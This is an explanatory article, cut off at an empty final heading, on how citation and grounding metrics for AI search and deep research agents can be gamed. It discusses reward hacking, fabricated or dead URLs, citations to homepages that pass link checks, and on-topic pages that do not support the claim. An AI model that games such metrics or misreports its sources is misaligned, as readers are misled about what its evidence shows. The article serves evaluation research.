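# How citation and grounding metrics are gamed in evaluations of AI answers that cite the web

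## How answers that cite the web are scored

Citation and grounding metrics measure how well the web pages an AI system cites support its answer. Chatbots with web search attach links to their statements so that readers can check them, as do deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Developers and researchers score the links on whether they load, whether the pages cover the right subject, and whether the pages support the statements. A system can score well on some of these checks and still source its answers badly. When the score rises but the sourcing does not improve, people say the metric is being gamed, which need not imply any intention on the model's part.

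### From question to cited answer

To answer a question from the web, a model searches, reads the results, writes an answer and cites its sources. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, describes this sequence for the company's Claude models. The model decides whether a question needs a search, Anthropic's servers run the queries and return the results, the model may search again, and the final response includes citations. Each citation contains the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text. Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes much the same sequence, except that a citation also marks where the cited part of the answer begins and ends. Neither kind of citation shows whether the page supports the sentence, which has to be checked separately.

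Deep research agents add steps between a web page and the answer that cites it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems in which one component summarises the pages that a search returns, another turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Both facts and citations can get lost at each step. In MS-Agent, where the summarising component (running on GPT-5 nano) handles one page at a time, 0.9% of the sampled summary sentences contained a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where the same component summarises all the pages for a query together, the figure was 62.0%. The two systems differ in other ways too, so merging pages may not explain the whole gap.

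### The scoring pipeline

An evaluation extracts the claims from the finished answer, pairs each with its citations, fetches the cited pages, checks whether they support the claims, and turns the results into a score. A claim is a single factual statement that someone can check on its own, though many evaluations instead check whole sentences, which may contain several claims.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring method that starts with an ordinary program, with no language model in it. The program splits a report into sentences, finds the links, and pairs each sentence with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it. The program then fetches every cited page. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answer, compares each sentence with the cited page and decides, yes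 or no, whether the page is about the same topic and whether it supports the specific facts.

Other evaluations divide the work differently. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the claims as well as check them. The judge also merges duplicates, so a report gets credit only once for the same fact from the same page. The judges in *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a set of 130 long search tasks, use one tool to extract names, prices and addresses from the answer and another to compare them with the cited page. They separately test whether the answer meets the task's requirements, because a correct answer can have useless citations.

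### The basic measures

Link validity and relevance are properties of a citation, but support depends on both the claim and the cited page. A page supports a claim if its text shows the claim to be true as stated. Precision and recall both count support, but precision divides by the number of citations and recall by the number of claims.

- Link validity = citations whose address loads a page ÷ all citations
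- Relevance = citations whose page is about the same subject as the claim ÷ all citations
- Citation precision = citations that support the claim they are attached to ÷ all citations
- Citation recall = claims whose attached citations support them ÷ all claims
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is closer to the lower of the two. With precision at 100% and recall at 10%, the ordinary average is 55% but F1 is only about 18%.

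Suppose someone asks about an imaginary Harrow Bridge, and the system answers with four claims and three citations.

| Claim | Cited page | Loads | Same subject | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | The county council's homepage | yes | no | no |
| It is 412 metres long. | A local history page about the bridge that gives no length | yes | yes | no |
| About 18,000 vehicles cross it each day. | A traffic report with that figure | yes | yes | yes |
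| The council repainted it in 2019. | None | – | – | no |

Link validity is 3/3 and relevance is 2/3. One of the three citations supports its claim, so precision is 1/3. One of the four claims has support, so recall is 1/4. F1 is 2 × 1/3 × 1/4 ÷ (1/3 + 1/4) = 2/7, or about 0.29. The score would be the same even if all four claims were true.

The same answer can also score differently under different counting rules. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives formulas for the two measures in Du and colleagues' scheme. Citation accuracy is the number of supported claim-and-page pairs divided by all distinct pairs, averaged over tasks. Effective citations is the average number of supported pairs per task. The bridge answer has a citation accuracy of 1/3 and 1 effective citation. Its sentence about repainting has no citation, so it forms no pair and isn't counted.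 Because accuracy is averaged over tasks, a report with three citations counts as much as one with three hundred, which is a good reason to read the two measures together. In the results Du and colleagues published in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had 94.0% accuracy and 9.8 effective citations per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 81.4% and 111.2.

A metric's name can also mislead. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, gives a recall of zero to a claim that needs a citation and lacks one, as in the bridge example. But its prompt for "citation precision" requires only that the cited text contain some key points of the statement. The local history page could pass that test, which would raise precision from 1/3 to 2/3. *ResearcherBench* (2025) calls the share of cited claims that their sources support "faithfulness", although this measure cannot show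 whether the model used those sources to reach its answer. Its "groundedness" measures citation coverage. If every claim with a link counts as covered, the bridge answer scores 3/4, while its recall is 1/4.

Pages that fail to load can also distort scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that such systems fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, and argues that support scores overstate reliability when evaluators assume that every cited address can be fetched. If the council's homepage were a dead link and the evaluator discarded it, the bridge answer's precision would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But a failed link does not prove fabrication. Onweller and colleagues traced failures to removed pages, paywalls, blocks against automated visitors and timeouts.

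### Where the measures came from

The test for support goes back to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which calls its standard "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to this source, [statement]". Simple inference is allowed, so a page with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out. By design, the test does not measure the quality of the source or the truth of the statement, so an answer that faithfully repeats a bad page passes.

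In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) scored answers on citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence. They used both because a response that cited every page on the internet for each statement would have high recall but almost no precision. Citations that each support only part of a sentence still count towards precision if together they support all of it. For example, if one page says that cycling is good for the heart and another says that it lowers cholesterol, both count when cited for a sentence that makes both points. Human annotators scored answers that Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat gave in February and March 2023. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. All four systems are long out of date, and the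 figures matter now mainly as the first audit of their kind.

Because human annotation is slow and expensive, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that replaces annotators with a natural language inference model, which tests whether one text entails another. Recall measures whether all the passages cited for a statement, joined together, entail it. A citation fails on precision if its statement lacks full support, or if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support it without that passage. A redundant citation passes if it would be enough by itself, because people also cite more than the minimum. Gao and colleagues also tested their metrics against two shortcuts. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, lists nine studies that reused ALCE.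 ALCE used fixed collections of text, so dead links and citations to homepages became a problem only when evaluators moved to the live web.

### Reward hacking and its lookalikes

Once developers use a citation score to train a system or to choose between systems, it becomes a stand-in for what they want, which is an answer whose sources bear it out. Reward hacking is the case where a system scores well on the stand-in while doing worse on the goal itself. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁ for the expected score on the stand-in and J₂ for the expected score on the true goal. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

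J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, a move from π to π′ raises the measured score and lowers the real one. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but rewards only the attic. The robot earns 1 point for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, although the owner values the second result twice as much.

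Link validity is hackable in this sense. An answer that cites a homepage scores higher than one that cites the right report behind a paywall, even though its sourcing is worse, because the homepage loads and the report does not. When people talk about gaming citations, they mean something a little broader than this definition. They also include adding useless but harmless links, which raises the score without lowering the quality of the sourcing and so would not satisfy the second inequality.

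A metric can be hackable without any given model having learned to hack it. A useless citation may be a plain error, a habit that the metric happens not to penalise, or a result of training on the metric. These three causes can produce identical scores, and establishing each one requires different evidence.

Citation failures that are plain errors should become more common as the task gets harder. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave models a question and twenty documents, and scored the citations only when the answer was correct, so that wrong answers would not count as citation failures. Qwen3-32B cited 99.8% of the evidence when one document held the answer, but 73.8% when it had to chain facts from two to four documents. Plain errors should also become less common when the system gets better source material and the scoring stays the same. Hirsch and colleagues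 told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it raw excerpts instead of written notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5%, as one would expect if the fault were in the workflow.

To show that a habit is unpenalised, one has to score the same answers with both the lax check and a stricter one, and find that the habit lowers the score only under the stricter one. One also needs a reason to think that the metric did not cause the habit. In the 2023 audit, for example, Liu and colleagues observed that some search engines often copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, and suspected that this raised citation precision even where the copied text had little to do with the question. Developers could not have trained those systems on the audit's metric, because it had not yet appeared.

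Showing that a model learned to game a metric through training takes the most evidence. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when optimising for a proxy leaves a system worse at the true goal than the base policy, the behaviour it started from. Testing for it therefore requires at least a comparison of the same model before and after training, with an independent measure of sourcing. Even that comparison can mislead. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models from the Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 families with versions that had been trained further, all answering from memory. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated probability of a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the last stage. But base models seldom cite at all. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers,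 compared with 76.3% for the released version, so it had far fewer chances to invent one. The later models may also just have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply references.

Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would take an experiment that trains two copies of the same starting model on the same data, with a different citation reward for each. If useless citations become more common only in the copy trained on the lax score, the reward is the likely cause.

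## Homepages and other links that load but prove nothing

The easiest way to check a citation is to test whether its link works. A program requests the web address, checks the status code the server returns, and counts the link as live or dead without reading the page. A publisher's homepage almost always passes, whatever claim it is cited for.

### How a program checks a link

Every web server answers a request with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, and those in the 300s redirect the visitor to another address. Codes in the 400s mean the request failed. The common ones are 404 (page not found), 410 (page permanently removed), 403 (access refused) and 429 (too many requests). Codes in the 500s mean a fault on the server.

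Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch describe a typical procedure in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Their program first sends a HEAD request, which asks for the status code without the page itself. Some servers reject such requests, so after a 403, 405 or 501 the program sends an ordinary GET request. It identifies itself as a normal browser because many sites block automated requests. A link counts as dead if the final code is in the 400s or 500s, the connection fails, or the server takes too long to respond. A final 403 doesn't count, because it usually means the site has blocked the program.

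A dead link may point to a page that has disappeared or to one that never existed. To tell which, the program looks up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The link is stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and otherwise it counts as fabricated.

They applied this to answers that ten systems had given to the questions in DeepResearch Bench. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed to load, including the 3–13% that count as fabricated. The abstract gives the sample as 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger figure probably covers all 23 systems in the benchmark's data. All ten are now old models. Four of them show the range:

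| System | Links | Did not load | Stale | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

About two thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links were stale, which suggests it had found real pages through an out-of-date index. None of GPT-4.1's were stale, which suggests it made up those addresses, although the sample contains only about 18 dead links.

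Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, but the true rates could be higher or lower. A real page counts as fabricated if the archive never saved it. Some sites also return a page for any address, and if the archive saved such a page for an invented address, that address counts as stale.

### Where the status code misleads

Some sites return a success code (200) with a page saying the article does not exist, which web developers call a soft 404. *ScholarEval* (2025), a system that assesses research ideas against the published literature, ran into this problem when testing the references of rival systems. Many publishers returned 200 for addresses that did not lead to the paper, and others returned 403. *ScholarEval* therefore counted a link as invalid only if it returned 404, 410 or a code in the 500s, and described the result as a lower bound.

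They also inspected some reports by hand and found far more bad links than the program had. Up to 90% of the references in a single report by Llama-3.3-70B were invalid, and up to 50% in a single report by Claude 4 Sonnet. Even with web search, GPT-4o-search-preview produced one report in which 22% of the links were invalid. Some working links led to the wrong paper, an error that checking status codes can't detect. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet credited a study to "Gong et al." but linked to a paper by Bakalarski and colleagues.

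Blocked requests are harder to interpret. In a second test, with questions that experts had written in 32 fields, Rao and colleagues got a 403 error for 6.6% of the addresses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly from academic publishers. They then opened a sample of unclear links in an automated browser. They judged 99.7% of the 383 links that had returned a 403 not to be dead, but only 15.9% displayed the page. Another 83.8% led to a paywall, a robot check or a similar barrier on a working site. Such a barrier shows that the site is running but not that the page exists, because a site may put up the same barrier for a made-up address.

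An evaluator must choose whether to count blocked links as live, count them as dead or leave them out, and the choice can matter more than the differences between models. Reddit, which limits automated requests, accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's addresses in the second test. Rao and colleagues spot-checked some of the Reddit links by hand and counted all of them as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5%. The rate is 10.4% if the Reddit links are left out and 26.7% if they are all counted as dead.

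More pages are lost when the evaluator also needs their text. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, retrieved 58.3% of the 396,670 addresses they collected from ten models' answers. Forums blocked their program most often, so the remaining pages were not a fair sample. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, got usable text from 63.2% of 39,059 addresses. Another 18.9% were off limits under robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site wants automated visitors to avoid, and 7.3% returned a 403 error. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical sources in Google's AI Overviews, excluded the 11.7% of cited pages it could not read and acknowledges that this under-represents sites that block automated access.

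Redirects are harmless when an article has moved, but some sites forward every missing article to the homepage. A program that follows the redirect records a 200 status code and counts the article as live, unless it compares the final address with the original one. Redirects can also expire. Gemini cites some sources through a redirect service, and once those links had lapsed, Chen and Koudas could tell from the link's title only which website was cited. This affected a small part of their data, since redirect links of any kind made up 1.8% of all citations.

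### Why a homepage is the safe choice

A homepage is more likely than a specific article to pass a link check, and paywalls are only one reason. A homepage also rarely moves, and a model can often guess its address from the publisher's name.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 citations to specific pages. Of these, 18.5% fail to load, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, and 600 of the working links support their claims. Every homepage loads, but none supports any of the claims.

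| What the system cites | Links that load | Links that support the claim | Link validity | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific pages throughout | 815 | 600 | 81.5% | 60% |
| Homepages in place of the dead links | 1,000 | 600 | 100% | 60% |
| Homepages throughout | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Replacing only the dead links with homepages raises validity by 18.5 points but gives the reader no new evidence. It also does a little harm by removing addresses that could still be useful. On that system's figures, 52 of the 185 dead links would be stale, so a reader could find the old pages by pasting their addresses into the Wayback Machine. Replacing the other 815 links as well removes all the support, yet both versions get a perfect score on the link check. A system that can't predict which of its links will fail does best on the check by citing only homepages.

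A model with fewer dead links has less to gain from the same switch. GPT-4.1, with 5.4% of its links dead, would gain at most 5.4 points.

Scores for source quality may not catch homepages either. *DREAM* (2026), a set of metrics for deep research agents, includes a measure of how authoritative the cited sources are. It cuts each address down to its domain, so an article on nature.com becomes nature.com, and an LLM judge rates the domain from 1 to 10. The journal's homepage therefore gets the same rating as any paper on the site. *DREAM* has a separate measure for support, which a homepage should fail. An evaluation that used only link validity and domain reputation could give full marks to a report that cited only the homepages of reputable journals.

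### Homepage citation in practice

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, is an early report of the behaviour. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, and marked the answers by hand.

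Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's homepage instead of the article, though CJR gives no count. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages. A link checker would pass the homepages and fail the error pages, but neither takes the reader to the article. The researchers could tell because they knew the correct address for every excerpt, which evaluators of open-ended questions usually don't. They ran each query only once, on a task that few people use these tools for, and both Grok models are long out of date.

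Later tests have not settled how often AI answers cite homepages. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, 31% of the answers had significant problems with sourcing. That figure combines missing sources, incorrect sources and sources that did not support the answer, without counting homepages separately.

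No scholarly study appears to have counted homepage citations separately. The available figures come from *URL Freshness in LLM-Generated Answers* (Bhan, 2025), published by the chief executive of Search Atlas, which sells search-optimisation software. The company sampled 30,000 citations from each of three providers in late October and early November 2025, with web search switched on. Homepages made up 48.6% of the citations from Perplexity, 11.3% from OpenAI and 7.1% from Gemini. The company does not name the model versions or describe the questions, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

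Bhan also reports on a sample of answers without web search from earlier in October. About 81% of Gemini's citations were homepages, while over 91% of OpenAI's were still specific pages. Bhan does not report how many of OpenAI's specific addresses worked. If many were invented, Gemini would do better on a link check because it cited mostly homepages.

The contrast also suggests that models may cite homepages for reasons other than gaming a metric. A model that has not searched may remember a newspaper's web address but not the address of any particular article, and so cite the homepage even if no metric rewards it. The comparison is loose because the two samples come from different weeks and perhaps from different questions, but an evaluator should rule out this explanation before blaming a reward.

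No published experiment seems to have varied the reward for working links to see whether a model then cites more homepages. CJR's test shows what Grok 2 did, but not how xAI trained it.

### Repairing dead links

Rao and colleagues also released a small link checker, urlhealth, that a model can use while it writes. The tool sorts addresses into four groups. An address that returns 200 is live. One that returns 404 is dead if the Wayback Machine has a copy and probably fabricated if it has none. The tool labels any other result unknown.

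Three models used the tool to check and correct their links over several rounds on 435 of the expert questions. The share of links that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool was less useful to GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, which kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case over 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links still didn't work.

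The rates below 1% leave out the unknown group, which made up 10% to 20% of the addresses. When the authors opened a sample of unknown links from the same three models' earlier answers, 8.5% to 13.5% were dead, depending on the model. If the same shares held after the repair, the true failure rates would be roughly 1.5% to 3%. The repair tool, which has 83 lines of code, would still have produced a large improvement.

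But the repair doesn't test whether the page supports the claim, because urlhealth counts any address that returns 200 as live. A model whose link fails can find the right page, cite another page on the same subject, fall back on the homepage or delete the citation. All four remove the warning, but only the first reliably gives the reader the evidence. The study did not measure support or count homepages, so we can't tell from its results which of these the models did. Even a working link doesn't guarantee support, since Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of the citations to pages they could read misreported the source.

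### What to require instead

The simplest remedy is to reject root addresses, meaning those with nothing after the domain name. A program can do this without fetching the page. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a model for legal and news research, describes a reward for correct citation format that can include whether an address is complete, and gives a bare homepage as an example of an incomplete one. The report doesn't give a separate result for that part of the reward. A model can also easily get round the rule by citing a newspaper's politics section or a company's "About us" page, which has a longer address and loads just as reliably but usually supports the claim no better than the homepage.

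A stricter rule is to require the specific page. When the evaluator knows the right address, as the Tow Center did, a program can compare it with the cited one. Most questions have no single right page, but the evaluator can still require the system to cite only pages it retrieved during its search. Rao and colleagues suggest a similar restriction. When Chen and Koudas replayed their questions in 2026 through GPT-5.4 nano with web search, the model cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Such a restriction should prevent fabricated addresses, but it would still allow a homepage that appeared in the search results.

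A stricter test requires the system to quote the passage it relies on, and a program then looks for those words in the text of the cited page. A homepage, a soft 404, a robot check, or a front page reached through a redirect fails unless the words are on it. Anthropic's citations already include a short extract from the page, so this check is already possible for some systems. The page's text can be hard to get, however. Some sites block automated visitors, and 11.5% of the pages that Chen and Koudas downloaded needed JavaScript to show their main text, so a simple program would find no match on them. Pages also change, so the system should save a copy of what it read when it wrote the answer. A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim, so someone has to compare the two.

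Two checks that take less work deal with errors described above. *Thomson* compares the written reference with the link and requires both to identify the same document, which would catch the paper credited to Gong. For soft 404s and blanket blocking, the program can request a made-up address on the same site. If the site returns the same code for both addresses, the code can't be used to tell whether the cited page exists.

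None of these rules should ban homepages outright, because a homepage is sometimes the right source. It can support a claim about the site itself, such as what a company says it sells or whether a service is accepting new users. Many small businesses, conferences and software projects have only one page. In the Harrow Bridge example, the county council's homepage couldn't support a claim about the year the bridge opened, but it could well support one about how to report a fault to the council. Cases like this are common in questions about companies. In Chen and Koudas's data on home internet providers, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, and some of the facts customers want may well be on the homepages.

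Treating a root address as a reason to look closer therefore makes more sense than failing it automatically. If the evaluation tests whether cited pages support the claims, it should test homepages in the same way. If it doesn't, the evaluator can at least publish the share of links that are root addresses next to the share that load. A reader who sees that 99% of the links load and half of them are homepages can judge how much to rely on the first number.

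## On-topic pages that do not support the claim

A system can avoid citing homepages and still cite pages that cover the right subject but lack the fact in question, like the local history page in the Harrow Bridge example. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe another case in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of conversations in which chatbots must cite their sources. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short questions for testing language models, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists and the model got its details right, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time, the opposite of what the model wrote.

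A model can cite an on-topic page without reading it. Search engines rank pages by how well they match a query, so if the model searches for the subject of a claim, the first result will usually be on topic.

### How a support check works

In their support check, Onweller and colleagues tell the LLM judge to compare the facts, numbers and dates in each sentence with the cited page. The judge gives a 1 if the page supports or is consistent with them, and a 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves the matter uncertain. For the relevance check, they cut the page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. That is usually enough to identify a page's subject, but the figure needed to check a claim may be in a table near the end.

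The result also depends on how the evaluator extracts the claims. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, reports that a bug had reduced about 11% of the extracted claims to bare reference fragments. The judge marked these fragments as unsupported because they contained no claim to assess, and Jeong had to extract and judge those claims again.

Careful readers can disagree about what counts as support. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check the same claims against the cited papers, and the students agreed on 92.5% of the claims. Most of the disagreements arose because one student required the source's exact terms while the other accepted a paraphrase.

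### Snippets, abstracts and full text

Many evaluations never open the cited page. SAFE, a widely used earlier method, splits an answer into claims and runs five web searches for each one. A model then reads the snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result, and decides whether they support the claim. This tests whether something on the web appears to confirm the claim, not whether the cited page does.

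The HalluHard judge also starts with searches, but then opens some of the results, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per round. A program splits the documents into blocks and selects the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words in all, for the judge to read. "Full text" therefore means that the judge can draw on any part of a document, though it may not read all of it.

Fan and colleagues compared three automated judges with the two students' agreed verdicts on about 120 claims from ten answers.

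| Judge | What it reads | Agreement on whether the reference is correct | Agreement on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | Pages it finds itself | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard judge | Passages from full documents | 97.0% | 87.9% |

Snippets were nearly as good as full text for checking the reference itself, but worse for checking whether it supported the claim. On support, SAFE and the HalluHard judge differ by only about seven claims, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. In about half of the cases where SAFE was wrong and the HalluHard judge was right, the error came from text missing from the snippets. In one case, a model cited a review of leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, for a claim about a rare particle decay. The review discusses that decay, but the snippets showed only that it was a general review,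 so SAFE rejected the claim.

Errors of this kind penalise valid citations of long documents. An ambiguous phrase in a snippet can also appear to confirm a false claim. A system that developers tune against a snippet-based judge would therefore score highest by stating only facts that appear in search results, whether or not the pages it cites contain them.

An abstract gives a judge more text than a snippet but less than the full paper. Jeong's judge was given only titles and abstracts, and it rated 15.9% of citations as not supporting their claims. When a sample of 149 citations was judged again from the full text, the rate was 16.1%. Using abstracts instead of full text therefore doesn't seem to change the overall rate much, although individual verdicts may have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

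### Fourteen models on three checks

Onweller and colleagues (May 2026) applied all three checks to reports by 14 models, using questions from two existing benchmarks. They report using 130 questions, but some of the models' success rates at producing a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with that number. Those rates would fit 30 questions per model.

Across the 11 proprietary models, 94.1% to 100% of links worked and 80.7% to 95.7% of citations were relevant, but only 38.9% to 76.8% of citations supported their claims. The table shows seven of these models. Its last column divides the support rate by the relevance rate to estimate how often an on-topic page supports the claim, assuming that an off-topic page never does.

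| Model | Links work | Relevant | Support the claim | Share of relevant citations that support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 65% |
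| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 60% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 2 points apart on relevance and 29 points apart on support. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159, so someone who checked only whether the links worked would consider it the most reliable model in the table.

The three open-weight models often failed to produce a cited report. OSS-120B produced one for 40% of the questions, and 24.4% of its citations supported their claims. Pixtral Large produced one for only 16.7%, too few for its other scores to mean much.

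### Why support fell as agents searched more

In the same paper, Onweller and colleagues tested how the amount of searching affects citations by limiting GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which for these agents are mostly searches and page visits. Link validity and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, while support fell.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, support | Claude Opus 4.6, support |
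|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline fall of about 42% is the average of two percentage-point falls, 61.9 for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. Opus 4.6 barely changed after 50 calls.

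The authors attribute the fall to information overload. In their account, as the model gathers more pages, it can still identify the on-topic ones but mixes up which page contained which fact. Hirsch and colleagues found far more mistakes in summaries of many pages at once than in summaries of single pages, which fits this explanation. But the scoring method could produce much the same pattern even if the model never mixed up its sources.

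An agent that has searched more may write longer passages, with its own comparisons and conclusions between the links. Because a citation in this method also covers the uncited sentences before it, the judge checks all of them against the cited page, even if the link was intended only for the last one. The extra sentences are on the page's subject, so relevance stays high while support falls.

The method also checks each cited page separately, so when a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, both citations can fail. Liu and colleagues' rule would count both towards precision. Agents that search more have more pages to combine, so this could lower their scores too.

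Claims may also become harder to support as the search widens. A report written after two tool calls can contain little more than what one or two pages say. A wide search adds dates, amounts and exceptions, and the judge can find any of these missing from the cited page.

Some of the fall could be noise. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each score, but the scores at 2 calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 supporting) and 5 for Opus 4.6 (4 supporting). With 11 out of 14, the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 92%. The results also don't fit well with the main benchmark. The proprietary models made 73 to 211 tool calls there, yet GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than it did in this experiment with any limit of 10 calls or more.

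GPT-5.4's decline is probably too large to be only noise, but the experiment can't show that overload caused it. Two further tests would help. One is to rescore the same reports, counting only the sentence next to each link. If the decline shrinks, the rule about uncited sentences was partly responsible. The other is to give a model a fixed list of claims to source and increase the number of pages it can choose from. If support still falls, the overload explanation becomes much stronger, because the claims haven't changed.

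### What web search repairs

HalluHard separates citations to the wrong source from citations to a real source that lacks the claimed content. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. In law, research and medicine, the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims in every answer. GPT-5 mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had 5 to 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.

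For each claim it samples, the judge checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source fully supports the content. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues report both failure rates for the research questions, with and without web search. The last column subtracts the reference failures from the claims that failed either check, leaving claims that have a correct reference but aren't fully supported by the source.

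| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Web search greatly reduced both reference and content failures, but the two rates overlap. The published instructions for legal questions require the judge to fail the content whenever the reference fails, and the instructions for research questions are similar. A model's content score therefore improves when it stops inventing references.

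For GPT-5.2, this overlap accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Search removed most of its bad references, but the share of claims with a correct reference and unsupported content only fell from 47.2% to 46.2%. Since far more of its references were correct with search, the rate of unsupported content among claims with a correct reference fell more, from 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, that rate fell from 74% to 24%.

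Part of the difference may be due to PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, according to Fan and colleagues. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model could write about them only from abstracts, snippets or memory, while the judge could look inside the documents. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 more often cited encyclopaedias and similar pages, which are easier to open. Opus 4.5's better score may therefore come partly from choosing pages it could read, whether or not they were suitable sources for the question.

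The benefit of search also varied by subject. On medical guidelines, search reduced the share of claims that failed in either way from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 85.6% to 29.2% for Opus 4.5. On legal questions, the share fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus 4.5 but rose slightly for GPT-5.2, from 33.5% to 35.6%. There are no results for Gemini with search because the judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned. The benchmark dates from February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

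### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

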